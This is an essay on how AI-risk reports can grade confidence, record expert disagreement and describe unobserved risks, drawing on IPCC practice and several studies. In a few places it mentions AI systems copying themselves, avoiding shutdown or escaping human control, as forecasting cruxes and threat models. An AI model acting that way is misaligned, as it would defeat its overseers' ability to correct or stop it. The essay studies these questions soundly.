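The mark should include the system tested, the date of the test and who paid for it. Otherwise, a preprint by university researchers looks the same as one by a company's staff.

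One rule could connect the marks to the grades. A finding that rests only on developers' reports would stay at medium confidence or below until somebody without a stake has checked it. This would sometimes give a true finding too low a grade, but the developer could fix that by giving outsiders access.

### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Biologists and governments worry that AI could teach untrained people laboratory skills that they might misuse. The question is how much uplift AI provides, meaning how much more a novice can do with an AI system than with other tools alone.

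The best evidence so far on practical work is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for more dangerous work with viruses. Of these participants, 76 could use the internet without AI, while 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

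Only four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) and five of the 76 others (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. One more success among the AI users would have made the rates nearly equal. The ratio of the AI users' success rate to that of the others has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

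The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at such low completion rates. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and practised forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success with AI only about 36% of the time.

They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial, in an unplanned analysis. It suggests AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These results point to a modest benefit, but researchers who reanalyse a disappointing trial have some freedom to choose an analysis that shows a benefit.

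Under GRADE, evidence from a randomised trial starts with a rating of high. There is little reason to lower it for bias. The participants knew which group they were in, but the judges didn't, and similar numbers in both groups dropped out or missed too many sessions (12 and 13). The rating drops one level for imprecision because the intervals are wide, and another for indirectness because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which somebody acting alone would have to obtain. That leaves a rating of low even for the models in the trial, and it would be very low for the models of late 2026.

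Other evidence is less direct. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but these tests don't measure what a novice can do with the answers. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues found few other studies in which novices did practical work. They describe these as short, limited to pilots of ten or fewer people, or both. Anthropic published one in September 2025, and the British government's AI Security Institute reported on the subject that December.

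Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both decisions may have been sensible, but being unable to rule out a risk is not the same as measuring it. Participants in the trial could use Opus 4, among other models.

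| Line of evidence | Type of source | Main weakness | Evidence on novices' practical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Preprint | Few completions, models of mid-2025 | Medium |
| Small practical studies | Developer's report, government test, preprint | Few participants or little time | Limited |
| Written tests of models | Mostly preprints | No novices and no laboratory | Limited |
| Precautionary safeguards | Developers' statements | No measurement of uplift | None |

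The trial's grade needs a note about its funding. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the models tested. The forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues declare no competing interests and report that the funders had no authority over the design. They also registered their main analysis in advance and published their code, which makes the result harder to distort.

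### How the wording follows the grade

The trial is better at ruling out a very large effect than at finding a small one, so a single grade would mislead. The finding needs two parts:

Access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task (medium confidence). It may have helped them modestly, but the evidence is limited and inconclusive (low confidence, medium agreement). The main source is one randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (preprint, partly industry-funded, summer 2025). The finding does not cover later models or people with laboratory training.

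The first part gets medium confidence because it rests on one trial at one site and partly on the unplanned analysis. The second gets low confidence because both intervals are consistent with no effect. It still belongs in the report because the subject is a major concern. "Inconclusive" fits better than "unresolved" because the written tests and the trial measured different things and don't contradict each other.

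The statistical model behind the pooled estimate puts the probability that AI helped novices at 85.5%, which is in the IPCC's range for "likely". But the IPCC's rules reserve that word for findings held with high confidence. The figure is reliable only if the model is, and an unplanned analysis of one small trial doesn't justify high confidence.

Different evidence would call for different sentences. The three cases below are invented:

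| New evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Several larger trials by independent teams agree on a ratio near 1.4 | AI models make novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks (high confidence). |
| A government trial finds a threefold increase with newer models, and a university trial of the same models finds none | Trials disagree on whether the models of 2026 help novices (unresolved). The two trials used different tasks. |
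| Only the developer has tested a new model, and reports a large increase | The developer reports that its model helped novices substantially. No independent team has checked this (developer's report, low confidence). |

The wording no longer includes "may" at the higher grades. *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, a checklist for medical treatment guidelines, applies a similar principle by matching the verb in each recommendation to the recommendation's strength. The developer's claim in the last row would not overturn the finding about mid-2025 models because it concerns a different model, so the report can include both with their dates.

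### Confidence mistaken for likelihood

Low confidence in a finding means the support for it is weak, not that the finding is probably false, but many readers will take "low confidence that AI helps novices" as reassurance. Readers can also mistake high confidence for high probability. Astronomers can have very high confidence that an asteroid is exceptionally unlikely to hit the Earth, and a hurried reader may remember only "very high".

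The IPCC contributed to the confusion between confidence and probability. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues recall in *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* that Moss and Schneider tied each level of confidence to a probability, such as 0 to 5% for very low confidence and 33 to 67% for medium. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped the numbers in 2010 and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability, but the everyday meaning of "confidence" hasn't changed.

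The International Agency for Research on Cancer groups substances and habits by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer, not by how many people they harm. In 2015 it put processed meat in the same group as tobacco, and some newspapers wrongly concluded that bacon was as dangerous as smoking. Readers could make the same mistake with an AI report that grades a minor harm "very high confidence" and a catastrophic one "low confidence", so the report should state the size of each harm separately.

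### Readers who misjudge the words

Readers misjudge likelihood words even when they know the words refer to probabilities. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities intended. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely." Readers did better when the numerical range appeared beside the word, so an AI report should include the range every time it uses a likelihood word.

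Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret a likelihood word differently depending on how serious the outcome is. They may take "unlikely" to mean one probability for a chatbot's factual error and another for a disaster, which is another reason to print the range.

The grade contains information that readers can't recover from the sentence alone. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) uses a collection of 8,094 graded statements from the IPCC's sixth assessment. In an earlier experiment, people without climate training saw a sample of the statements with the grades removed and chose among four levels for each. They got 36.2% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Only three people took part, so this is weak evidence. But it fits the practical problem that readers have little basis for judging a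 finding's certainty when a journalist quotes it without the grade.

Lacombe and colleagues gave the same task to language models. The best model without a search tool got 48.7% right, and most models rated the statements too high, especially those experts had graded low or medium. People who ask a chatbot what a report found may therefore be too certain of the findings unless the chatbot repeats the grade.

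### Authors who grade inconsistently

The IPCC's three working groups used different scales in the 2007 assessment. The group on cutting emissions reported only evidence and agreement, while the others used confidence or likelihood terms. The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010, also found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them. It is especially easy to give a vague statement a high confidence rating, because almost any result would be consistent with it.

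The 2010 guidance was partly a response to that review, and the political scientist Scott Janzwood later found that authors had widely adopted its confidence scale. They may still apply it inconsistently, because the guidance allows different confidence levels for the same evidence and agreement. Authors assessing AI risk would probably vary more, because computer scientists, economists and biologists have different ideas of what counts as robust evidence.

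Groups also tend to become overconfident as they discuss a question. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a judgment before the discussion starts, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't set the grade for everyone. A survey of outside experts can provide another check on agreement. IPBES adds that authors shouldn't leave out a controversial, very unlikely event with severe consequences just to reach consensus.

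The simplest test of consistency is to have two people grade a sample of the findings separately, from the same studies, before the team meets. If their grades often differ by more than one level, the team needs clearer rules before it grades the rest. Publishing how often the two agreed would let readers judge how much a difference between "low" and "medium" confidence means in that report.

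## Recording disagreement so that readers can use it

When authors grade a finding "unresolved", readers learn that competent people disagree, but not what they disagree about or whether more research would help. For that, the authors need to write an entry, a short account of one contested question. It has five parts:

1. the exact proposition in dispute
2. each position, in words its holders accept
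3. the evidence each side relies on
4. the kind of disagreement
5. an observation that would settle the question, or at least move one side

Each recorded disagreement must start with a proposition that one side affirms and the other denies. "AI is dangerous" is too vague, because people who argue about it may have different dangers in mind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) took conclusions about AI from guests on a popular podcast, paired optimistic ones with pessimistic ones on the same topic, and asked whether one person could hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs on existential risk (the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), but in only 37% of those on jobs and 26% of those on human relationships. Most of the apparent opponents on jobs and relationships were therefore making different claims, so a report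 would have no disputed proposition to record.

People who describe a view they reject tend to leave out whatever makes it reasonable. The simplest safeguard is to send the draft description to somebody who holds the view and ask whether they recognise it as what they believe. They approve only the description of their own view, so they can't use the review to weaken the description of the opposing one.

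The sample finding on young workers already contains most of an entry on the dispute over junior hiring. It lacks an example of evidence that would change the view of one side or both. Data on which firms had adopted AI, and when, would probably be such evidence.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Koçak and colleagues sort the premises of an argument into five types, and a disagreement can arise from any type. The examples below are not theirs.

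| Kind | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How many people lost money to cloned voices last year | Collecting data |
| Causes | Whether AI or remote work reduced junior hiring | Studies that can separate the two |
| Forecasts | Whether AI will do most office work by 2035 | Waiting, and checking earlier predictions |
| Definitions | Whether talking to a chatbot every day counts as a friendship | Agreeing on terms, or using two terms |
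| Values | Whether a gain for most people justifies a loss for some | Negotiation |

If a report recommends no policies, its writers shouldn't grade disputes about values. They can only point out that a dispute is about values and that no study will end it.

Many disputes combine causal questions with questions of value. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about two causal questions: whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about two questions of value, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action. Researchers can investigate the causal questions, so a report should give those their own entries.

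A single rating scale can also hide the difference between kinds of disagreement. In the Delphi study of 272 experts, participants rated how vulnerable various groups are to each AI risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Noetel calls the disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed. He calls the disagreement about responsibility largely normative. Experts may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether data centre owners should be held responsible for what other people's AI systems do.

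### Where the arguments part

The podcast study first appeared in December 2025. Its revised version, from September 2026, covers 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-interview series, from April 2018 to March 2026. Koçak and colleagues used language models for most of the work. Two models independently summarised each guest's views on the effects of AI and broke the arguments into premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and wrote a final one. This process produced 1,943 conclusions with the reasoning behind them.

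For existential risk, the researchers formed 9,182 pairs, each matching one speaker's optimistic argument with another speaker's pessimistic one. In 7,526 of them, the conclusions contradicted each other. The models then searched these pairs for the premises the speakers disagreed on, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if another one were resolved.

Guests state more facts than anything else, so if they disagreed equally often about everything, most disagreements would be about facts. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises:

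| Type of premise | Existential risk: root disagreements | Existential risk: all premises | Jobs: root disagreements | Jobs: all premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Causes and forecasts together account for about two thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk, and a larger share of those on jobs. All the differences in the table are statistically significant, although the difference for causes in the jobs debate is only barely so.

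The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI can be kept under control. LeCun thinks AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, and that many well-behaved systems can contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control over a system that keeps changing itself, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

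In the debate about relationships, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes companion chatbots, says these chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements but considers human contact preferable. Values made up 33.4% of the disagreements on this topic, compared with 25.6% of the premises. But the sample contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the difference may be due to chance.

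The method records a factual disagreement only if two guests make incompatible claims about the same thing, so its results don't show that people who argue about AI risk agree on the facts. If one guest talks about the history of technology and another about software bugs, they don't contradict each other, but they may disagree strongly about which facts matter.

The study also covers only one podcast, whose host picks the guests and likes technical subjects. Guests left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they didn't check the later comparison of opposing arguments. The study is limited evidence about AI experts in general, but it is still a useful hint for report authors, who might otherwise spend most of an entry on facts that neither side disputes.

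### What 272 experts agreed on

Finding out how many experts hold a view requires a survey, because text analysis can't show this. In a Delphi study, one of the more careful kinds of survey, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Noetel's Delphi panel of 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds.

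The study counts a rating on its five-point scale as a consensus if at least 90% of answers are within one point of the median and more than 60% are exactly on it. Experts reached this standard on whether developers of general-purpose AI bear high responsibility for most of the risks, and on many ratings of vulnerability, for example that AI users are extremely vulnerable to the concentration of power. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the standard, but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" did.

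Part of that difference may come from the rule. If the median is 5, the highest possible rating, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the group is already close to the required 60%. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half of the answers are 3. Noetel's conclusion that experts agree most about the extremes may be right, but this rule would tend to produce that result either way.

In the study's best-known result, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes additional precautions. The researchers set no consensus standard for these estimates because each expert had spread 100 points across five levels of harm. Noetel reports that the experts diverged sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophe, so a journalist would be wrong to write that "experts agree on a 10% risk."

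Two experts who gave the same number may still have meant different things, because a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. One could have been thinking about a pandemic and the other about a very expensive cyberattack.

The climate scientist Judith Curry, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, objects on principle to headcounts of experts. In *Consensus, or Not?*, Curry (2024) writes that the existence of a consensus "is not itself the evidence" and distinguishes a stable body of knowledge from a collective judgment that an institution asks scientists to make. Her objection is right for report writers, because they can read the studies themselves. If they also counted the experts' opinions, they would count the same studies twice.

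Readers who can't judge the studies themselves have good reason to care what most specialists think, provided the agreement came about in the right way. The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed three conditions for this, summarised in Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking*: the experts must share standards of evidence, several lines of evidence must point the same way, and the experts must come from varied backgrounds. An entry can therefore report a survey of specialists, but on a separate line from the evidence.

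A line that reports a panel's ratings should explain how the panel was chosen. Noetel's team could track responses to 826 direct invitations and referrals, of which 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. Other participants nominated themselves. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer for a survey on its risks, and each expert rated only the risks in their own field, which they may take more seriously than outsiders do. Noetel acknowledges both problems. Almost four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. The ratings still have some value, but these limits weaken any claim about what "AI experts" as a whole believe.

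### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what would change their minds, which anonymous expert ratings don't reveal. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran one on AI in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, describe how 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online.

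Half of the participants were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The other half were concerned AI specialists. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

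Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Those summaries are encouraging for anyone writing an entry, because they show that opponents can agree on a fair description of their dispute without settling it.

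The participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. If so, the sceptics would worry more, and if not, the concerned group would worry less. Yet on average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often argue about in public, were even less useful as cruxes.

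The sceptics said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds, whereas theoretical arguments mostly did not. Both groups would also change their estimates a good deal if colleagues they respect did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people assume those colleagues have learned something new. That is sensible, but it is another reason not to treat a headcount as evidence, because if ten experts follow one colleague, a survey records eleven changes of mind based on one piece of evidence.

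The groups were much closer on long-term questions. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, when asked about a wider range of bad outcomes, such as a halving of the population, over the next thousand years. Much of their dispute was about timing. An entry that gave only the figures for 2100 would make the sceptics look unconcerned, although several of them considered even a 1% risk far too high.

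Rosenberg and colleagues also found a difference that doesn't fit any of the five kinds. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. This is a dispute about what counts as evidence, and an entry should record it as one.

The participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. Both groups had taken an interest in AI risk for years. It is also not clear that the project failed by the standards of other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had taken part in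 such projects on various subjects. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

Report authors could use published arguments to identify the exact proposition in dispute and the kind of disagreement, then use a survey to learn how common each position is. An adversarial collaboration takes far more work, so it makes sense only for the few disputes that matter most, where the authors need to know what would change people's minds.

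### Which dissent to print

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, Beatty and Moore (2010) argue that requiring unanimity damages discussion among scientists and makes it less transparent. They think people should trust a conclusion because of the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority the others can't dismiss improves that quality. They recommend "deliberative acceptance", in which the group jointly accepts a conclusion and reports accurately that some members still disagree.

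Supporters of unanimity reply, in Hulme's summary, that science has authority because the same evidence should lead trained people to the same conclusion. If a panel publishes its disagreements, readers may suspect that its members didn't try hard enough to resolve them, or that personal bias prevented agreement. Opponents of regulation could also quote the minority and ignore everyone else.

Even if a panel publishes no dissent, opponents can find a dissenter outside it. This does more damage to a panel that bases its authority on unanimity, because one credible dissenter seems to refute it. Hulme cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts analysed the same data and reached quite different conclusions, so disagreement doesn't prove bias or laziness. Courts and parliaments have authority without unanimity. The IPCC's rules allow minority reports on its summaries, but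 governments and scientists rarely use this option.

A vote count is short, but it leaves out the reasons for disagreement. If a report says only that nine authors outvoted three, readers can't tell whether the three share an objection or have three different ones. Dang (2023) argues in *Minority Reports* that where no consensus exists, scientists should publish a minority report alongside the majority's, because a majority report alone can hide conflicting lines of evidence.

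Printing two positions side by side creates false balance, because readers may assume that both have similar support. In a well-known example, *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) found that slightly more than half of the articles sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to global warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it.

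An entry on a disagreement should show how much evidence supports each side. If six independent studies support one position and one small study supports the other, the entry should say so in its first line. It should describe both positions with equal fairness but give the second only a sentence.

Some dissent may not belong in the report at all. The historian Naomi Oreskes has suggested that dissent is inappropriate when scientists act in bad faith and they or their sponsors would lose money if others accepted the consensus. Miller notes that other philosophers have objected to this test. It would be hard to use for AI, because many of the people who understand the systems best have a financial interest in them, and bad faith is difficult to prove. It seems better to judge the work. A position belongs in the report if it rests on a study or an argument that meets the report's rules of evidence,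 and if its holders can name something that would count against it. They can't be expected to name a decisive test, since eight weeks of searching produced no question whose answer would close more than a small part of the gap over existential risk.

### When will advanced AI arrive?

Few disputes about AI get as much attention as the one over dates. Forecasts published in 2026 appear to differ by more than 20 years:

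| Source | What has to exist | Median or range |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | An automated coder | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, easier definition | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder definition | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
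| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

AI Futures, a small forecasting group, published its estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). An automated coder is a system that could take over the programming at a leading AI company. The dates from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, are from July 2026. The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), by the institute that ran the adversarial collaboration.

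The first and last rows don't contradict each other, because one covers only programming, while the institute asked about every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2029 but not expect a system that also outperforms the best lawyers, teachers and managers until 2050.

Two Metaculus questions give some idea of how much a definition matters. About 1,800 people answered one and 1,900 the other, yet the medians are four years apart. The harder question includes a robotics test in which the system has to assemble a complicated model car. If the two groups of forecasters are similar, the change of definition can account for the four years without any difference in optimism.

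The institute's condition has the opposite effect. Its experts gave a median probability of 80% that such a system will exist before 2100, and 2050 is their median date assuming it does. The chance that it exists by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, though panel medians don't multiply exactly. Without the condition, the median would be the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 62.5% of 80% is 50%. That year is later than 2050, so removing the condition widens the gap between the forecasts.

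Metaculus's forecast for its harder definition still differs by about 18 years from that of the institute's experts. Some of this gap must arise because the institute's question requires superiority in every occupation, but it doesn't require a robot, which should make it easier. The rest comes from differences between the forecasters. To separate the two causes, somebody would have to ask one group both questions.

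Asking both sides the same question doesn't always help, because they may interpret it differently. In the 2023 collaboration, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the published results that he found this question confusing, and asked whether it included a world in which people follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully serve them. Part of the 405-year gap may therefore come from different readings of the question, although the sceptics also thought that the world usually changes slowly.

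An entry should use the most specific definition available and keep the other dates out of the dispute. It might read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Proposition | By the end of 2035, AI will outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. |
| Sooner | AI will take over programming by about 2030. It will then speed up AI research, and the other occupations will follow within a few years. |
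| Later | Progress in programming won't carry over quickly to other work, and many tasks will go on needing people. The median date is 2050, if it happens before 2100. |
| Evidence | Sooner: the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Later: large changes in society have usually been slow. No study has measured how far automated programming speeds up progress in other occupations. |
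| Kind | A forecast that depends on a causal question. Definitions explain part of the difference between published dates, but nobody has measured how much. |
| What would move each side | No automated coder by the end of 2030 would count against "sooner". Rapid gains in other occupations within two years of one would count against "later". |
| Survey | Experts gave a median probability of 80% that such a system will exist before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). |

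The authors would still have to show the "sooner" row to AI Futures, which published a date for programming, not for this proposition. They would also have to ask some of the institute's experts whether the "later" row gives their reasons, because a median date doesn't include any. The reasons in that row come from the sceptics of 2023, who were answering different questions when AI systems were much weaker.

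## Reporting risks that have not been observed

A catastrophic loss of control is harder to report on than a dispute over dates, which people can settle by waiting. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. Nobody has observed a catastrophic one, in which the damage is also enormous and permanent. The IPCC faced a milder form of this problem in 2007, when it had to give figures for future sea level without knowing what the polar ice sheets would do.

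### The 2007 sea-level range

The IPCC's fourth assessment (IPCC, 2007) projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 m by the end of the century. It gave a separate range for each of six emissions scenarios, the lowest being 0.18 to 0.38 m and the highest 0.26 to 0.59 m. Most of the projected rise comes from seawater expanding as it warms.

The ice was hard to project because, over the previous decade, researchers had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet change much faster than their models simulated. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes three options the IPCC had: use the models and print warnings, present several rough estimates together, or call its own figure a probable lower bound. The IPCC chose to assume that the faster ice flow already under way would continue at the same rate until 2100. According to RealClimate (2007), a blog by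 climate scientists, that flow had been adding 0 to 0.7 mm a year to sea level, or at most 7 cm in a century.

The IPCC disclosed this in the heading of its table, which stated that the range excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The text added that ice could raise the upper limit by another 0.1 to 0.2 m if its flow increased in step with temperature, and that scientists understood too little to say how likely this was. A harbour engineer who read this could add 0.2 m to the upper limit of 0.59 m and plan for 0.79 m. But the printed upper limit was lower than the one in the 2001 assessment, and some newspapers reported that the IPCC had reduced its forecast.

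### Was the IPCC too cautious?

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) objected in *The Limits of Consensus* that a search for consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, which policymakers then remember as a number. In extracts that appear in Grist's *climate change the limits of consensus*, they point out that West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 m, yet the IPCC's 2007 summary for policymakers didn't mention it. The report's chapters explained the limits of the models, but in the summary the warnings became cryptic or disappeared. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC could have asked experts for their judgment where the models failed. They also wanted short special reports from smaller groups, perhaps even competing teams.

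Brysse and colleagues, who include Oppenheimer, argue more broadly that scientists tend toward "erring on the side of least drama", because they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They find that climate projections were mostly either accurate or too low, whereas a mere fear of being wrong would have produced errors in both directions. The 2001 assessment, for example, projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Brysse and colleagues attribute this tendency to the value scientists place on restraint and scepticism, which makes any dramatic claim look unprofessional.

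Several scientists who had worked on the 2007 report, including Solomon and Alley, rejected the criticism in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), calling some of Oppenheimer's statements misleading. According to Skeptical Science's summary, they argued that their report had stated that there was no consensus on how much fast ice loss could add to sea level rise. Richard Alley had earlier explained that many people wanted the IPCC to extrapolate, but that its scientists "don't know enough to give an answer". The climate scientist James Hansen quoted this remark in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*. Hansen thought his colleagues were far too reticent about the ice sheets, but even he accepted that the IPCC's caution is an asset because it makes the conclusions authoritative and widely accepted.

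A false alarm can damage scientists' credibility. In February 1992, NASA warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warm, no hole appeared, and the *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release until the agency had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues reply that credibility is of little value if scientists never use it to warn of a real hazard. An Arctic hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica did form in 2011.

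The evidence for a general bias is mixed. In *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018), most individual projections for high emissions exceed the IPCC's upper estimates, which fits the "least drama" thesis, although journals may also prefer studies with striking results. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a comparison with satellite measurements that found the earlier projections accurate. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the IPCC's second assessment projected 8 cm of rise for a period in which the sea rose by 9 cm. But that assessment underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by 2 cm, so other errors must have offset about half of that.

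The criticism of the 2007 table is stronger than the general thesis. Whatever the motive, the table gave a precise range that left out the least understood process, and readers took that range as complete.

An AI report can't correct for "least drama", the habit of understating risks, just by raising its estimates. Some of the most prominent AI scientists publicly warn of catastrophe, so the social pressure in their field may differ from that in climate science. Even a proven habit of understatement wouldn't show which higher estimate is right. *What lies beneath*, a report that calls climate change an existential risk, cites the habit as a reason to change how researchers study the subject, and the argument supports little more than that.

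### How the IPCC later handled the ice

In its sixth assessment, published in 2021, the IPCC improved how it reported what it didn't know. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is quantifiable when researchers can describe the possible outcomes with one well-founded probability distribution, but there is also ambiguity when reasonable researchers arrive at different distributions from the same facts. The first three IPCC assessments had treated rapid ice loss as improbable when it was ambiguous.

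The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gives two ranges for future sea-level rise. The first covers only processes in which there is at least medium confidence, and runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile across several methods. Every method therefore gives at least a 66% chance that the rise from these processes falls within the range, so the report calls it "likely". The second, wider range includes methods in which there is low confidence, such as one that allows tall ice cliffs to collapse, and the report attaches no likelihood term to it. The gap between the methods' results shows readers how much the researchers disagree.

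The report also included a storyline, which describes how events might unfold without giving a probability. According to NASA, if several ice processes sped up together under high emissions, they could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. The storyline's label, "low-likelihood, high-impact", was less successful. 10 Insights Climate Science's *4 high impact risks climate tipping elements* points out that the probabilities are not necessarily low, but that researchers can't narrow them down.

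AI researchers could adopt the separate ranges, the storyline and the rule against using likelihood words without a basis. They can't yet copy the calculation, because it compares distributions from physical models, and they have no such models of a loss of control.

### Four layers

A report on AI needs a cruder division, by the kind of observation behind each claim.

| Layer | What puts a claim here | What the finding has to state |
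|---|---|---|
| Observed in use | It affected people or systems outside a test, and records exist | The date, the system and who checked the records |
| Observed in tests | Researchers saw it under conditions they controlled | The instructions, any safeguards the testers removed, the number of runs |
| Extrapolated | It hasn't happened, but it follows from observations and further premises, each with some evidence | The premises, a review date and what would count against it |
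| Speculative | At least one premise it needs has no observation behind it | That premise, and who accepts or rejects it |

"Speculative" here describes the evidence and does not mean improbable. A risk's layer also doesn't indicate how bad the outcome would be. It doesn't replace the confidence grade either, because a single badly documented incident can deserve less confidence than a careful extrapolation from a hundred tests.

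Authors will argue most about where to draw the line between the two lower layers. They can settle some of this by listing the premises and identifying which observation, if any, supports each one. If they still disagree about whether a premise has any support, the report should say so.

### The agent incidents of 2026

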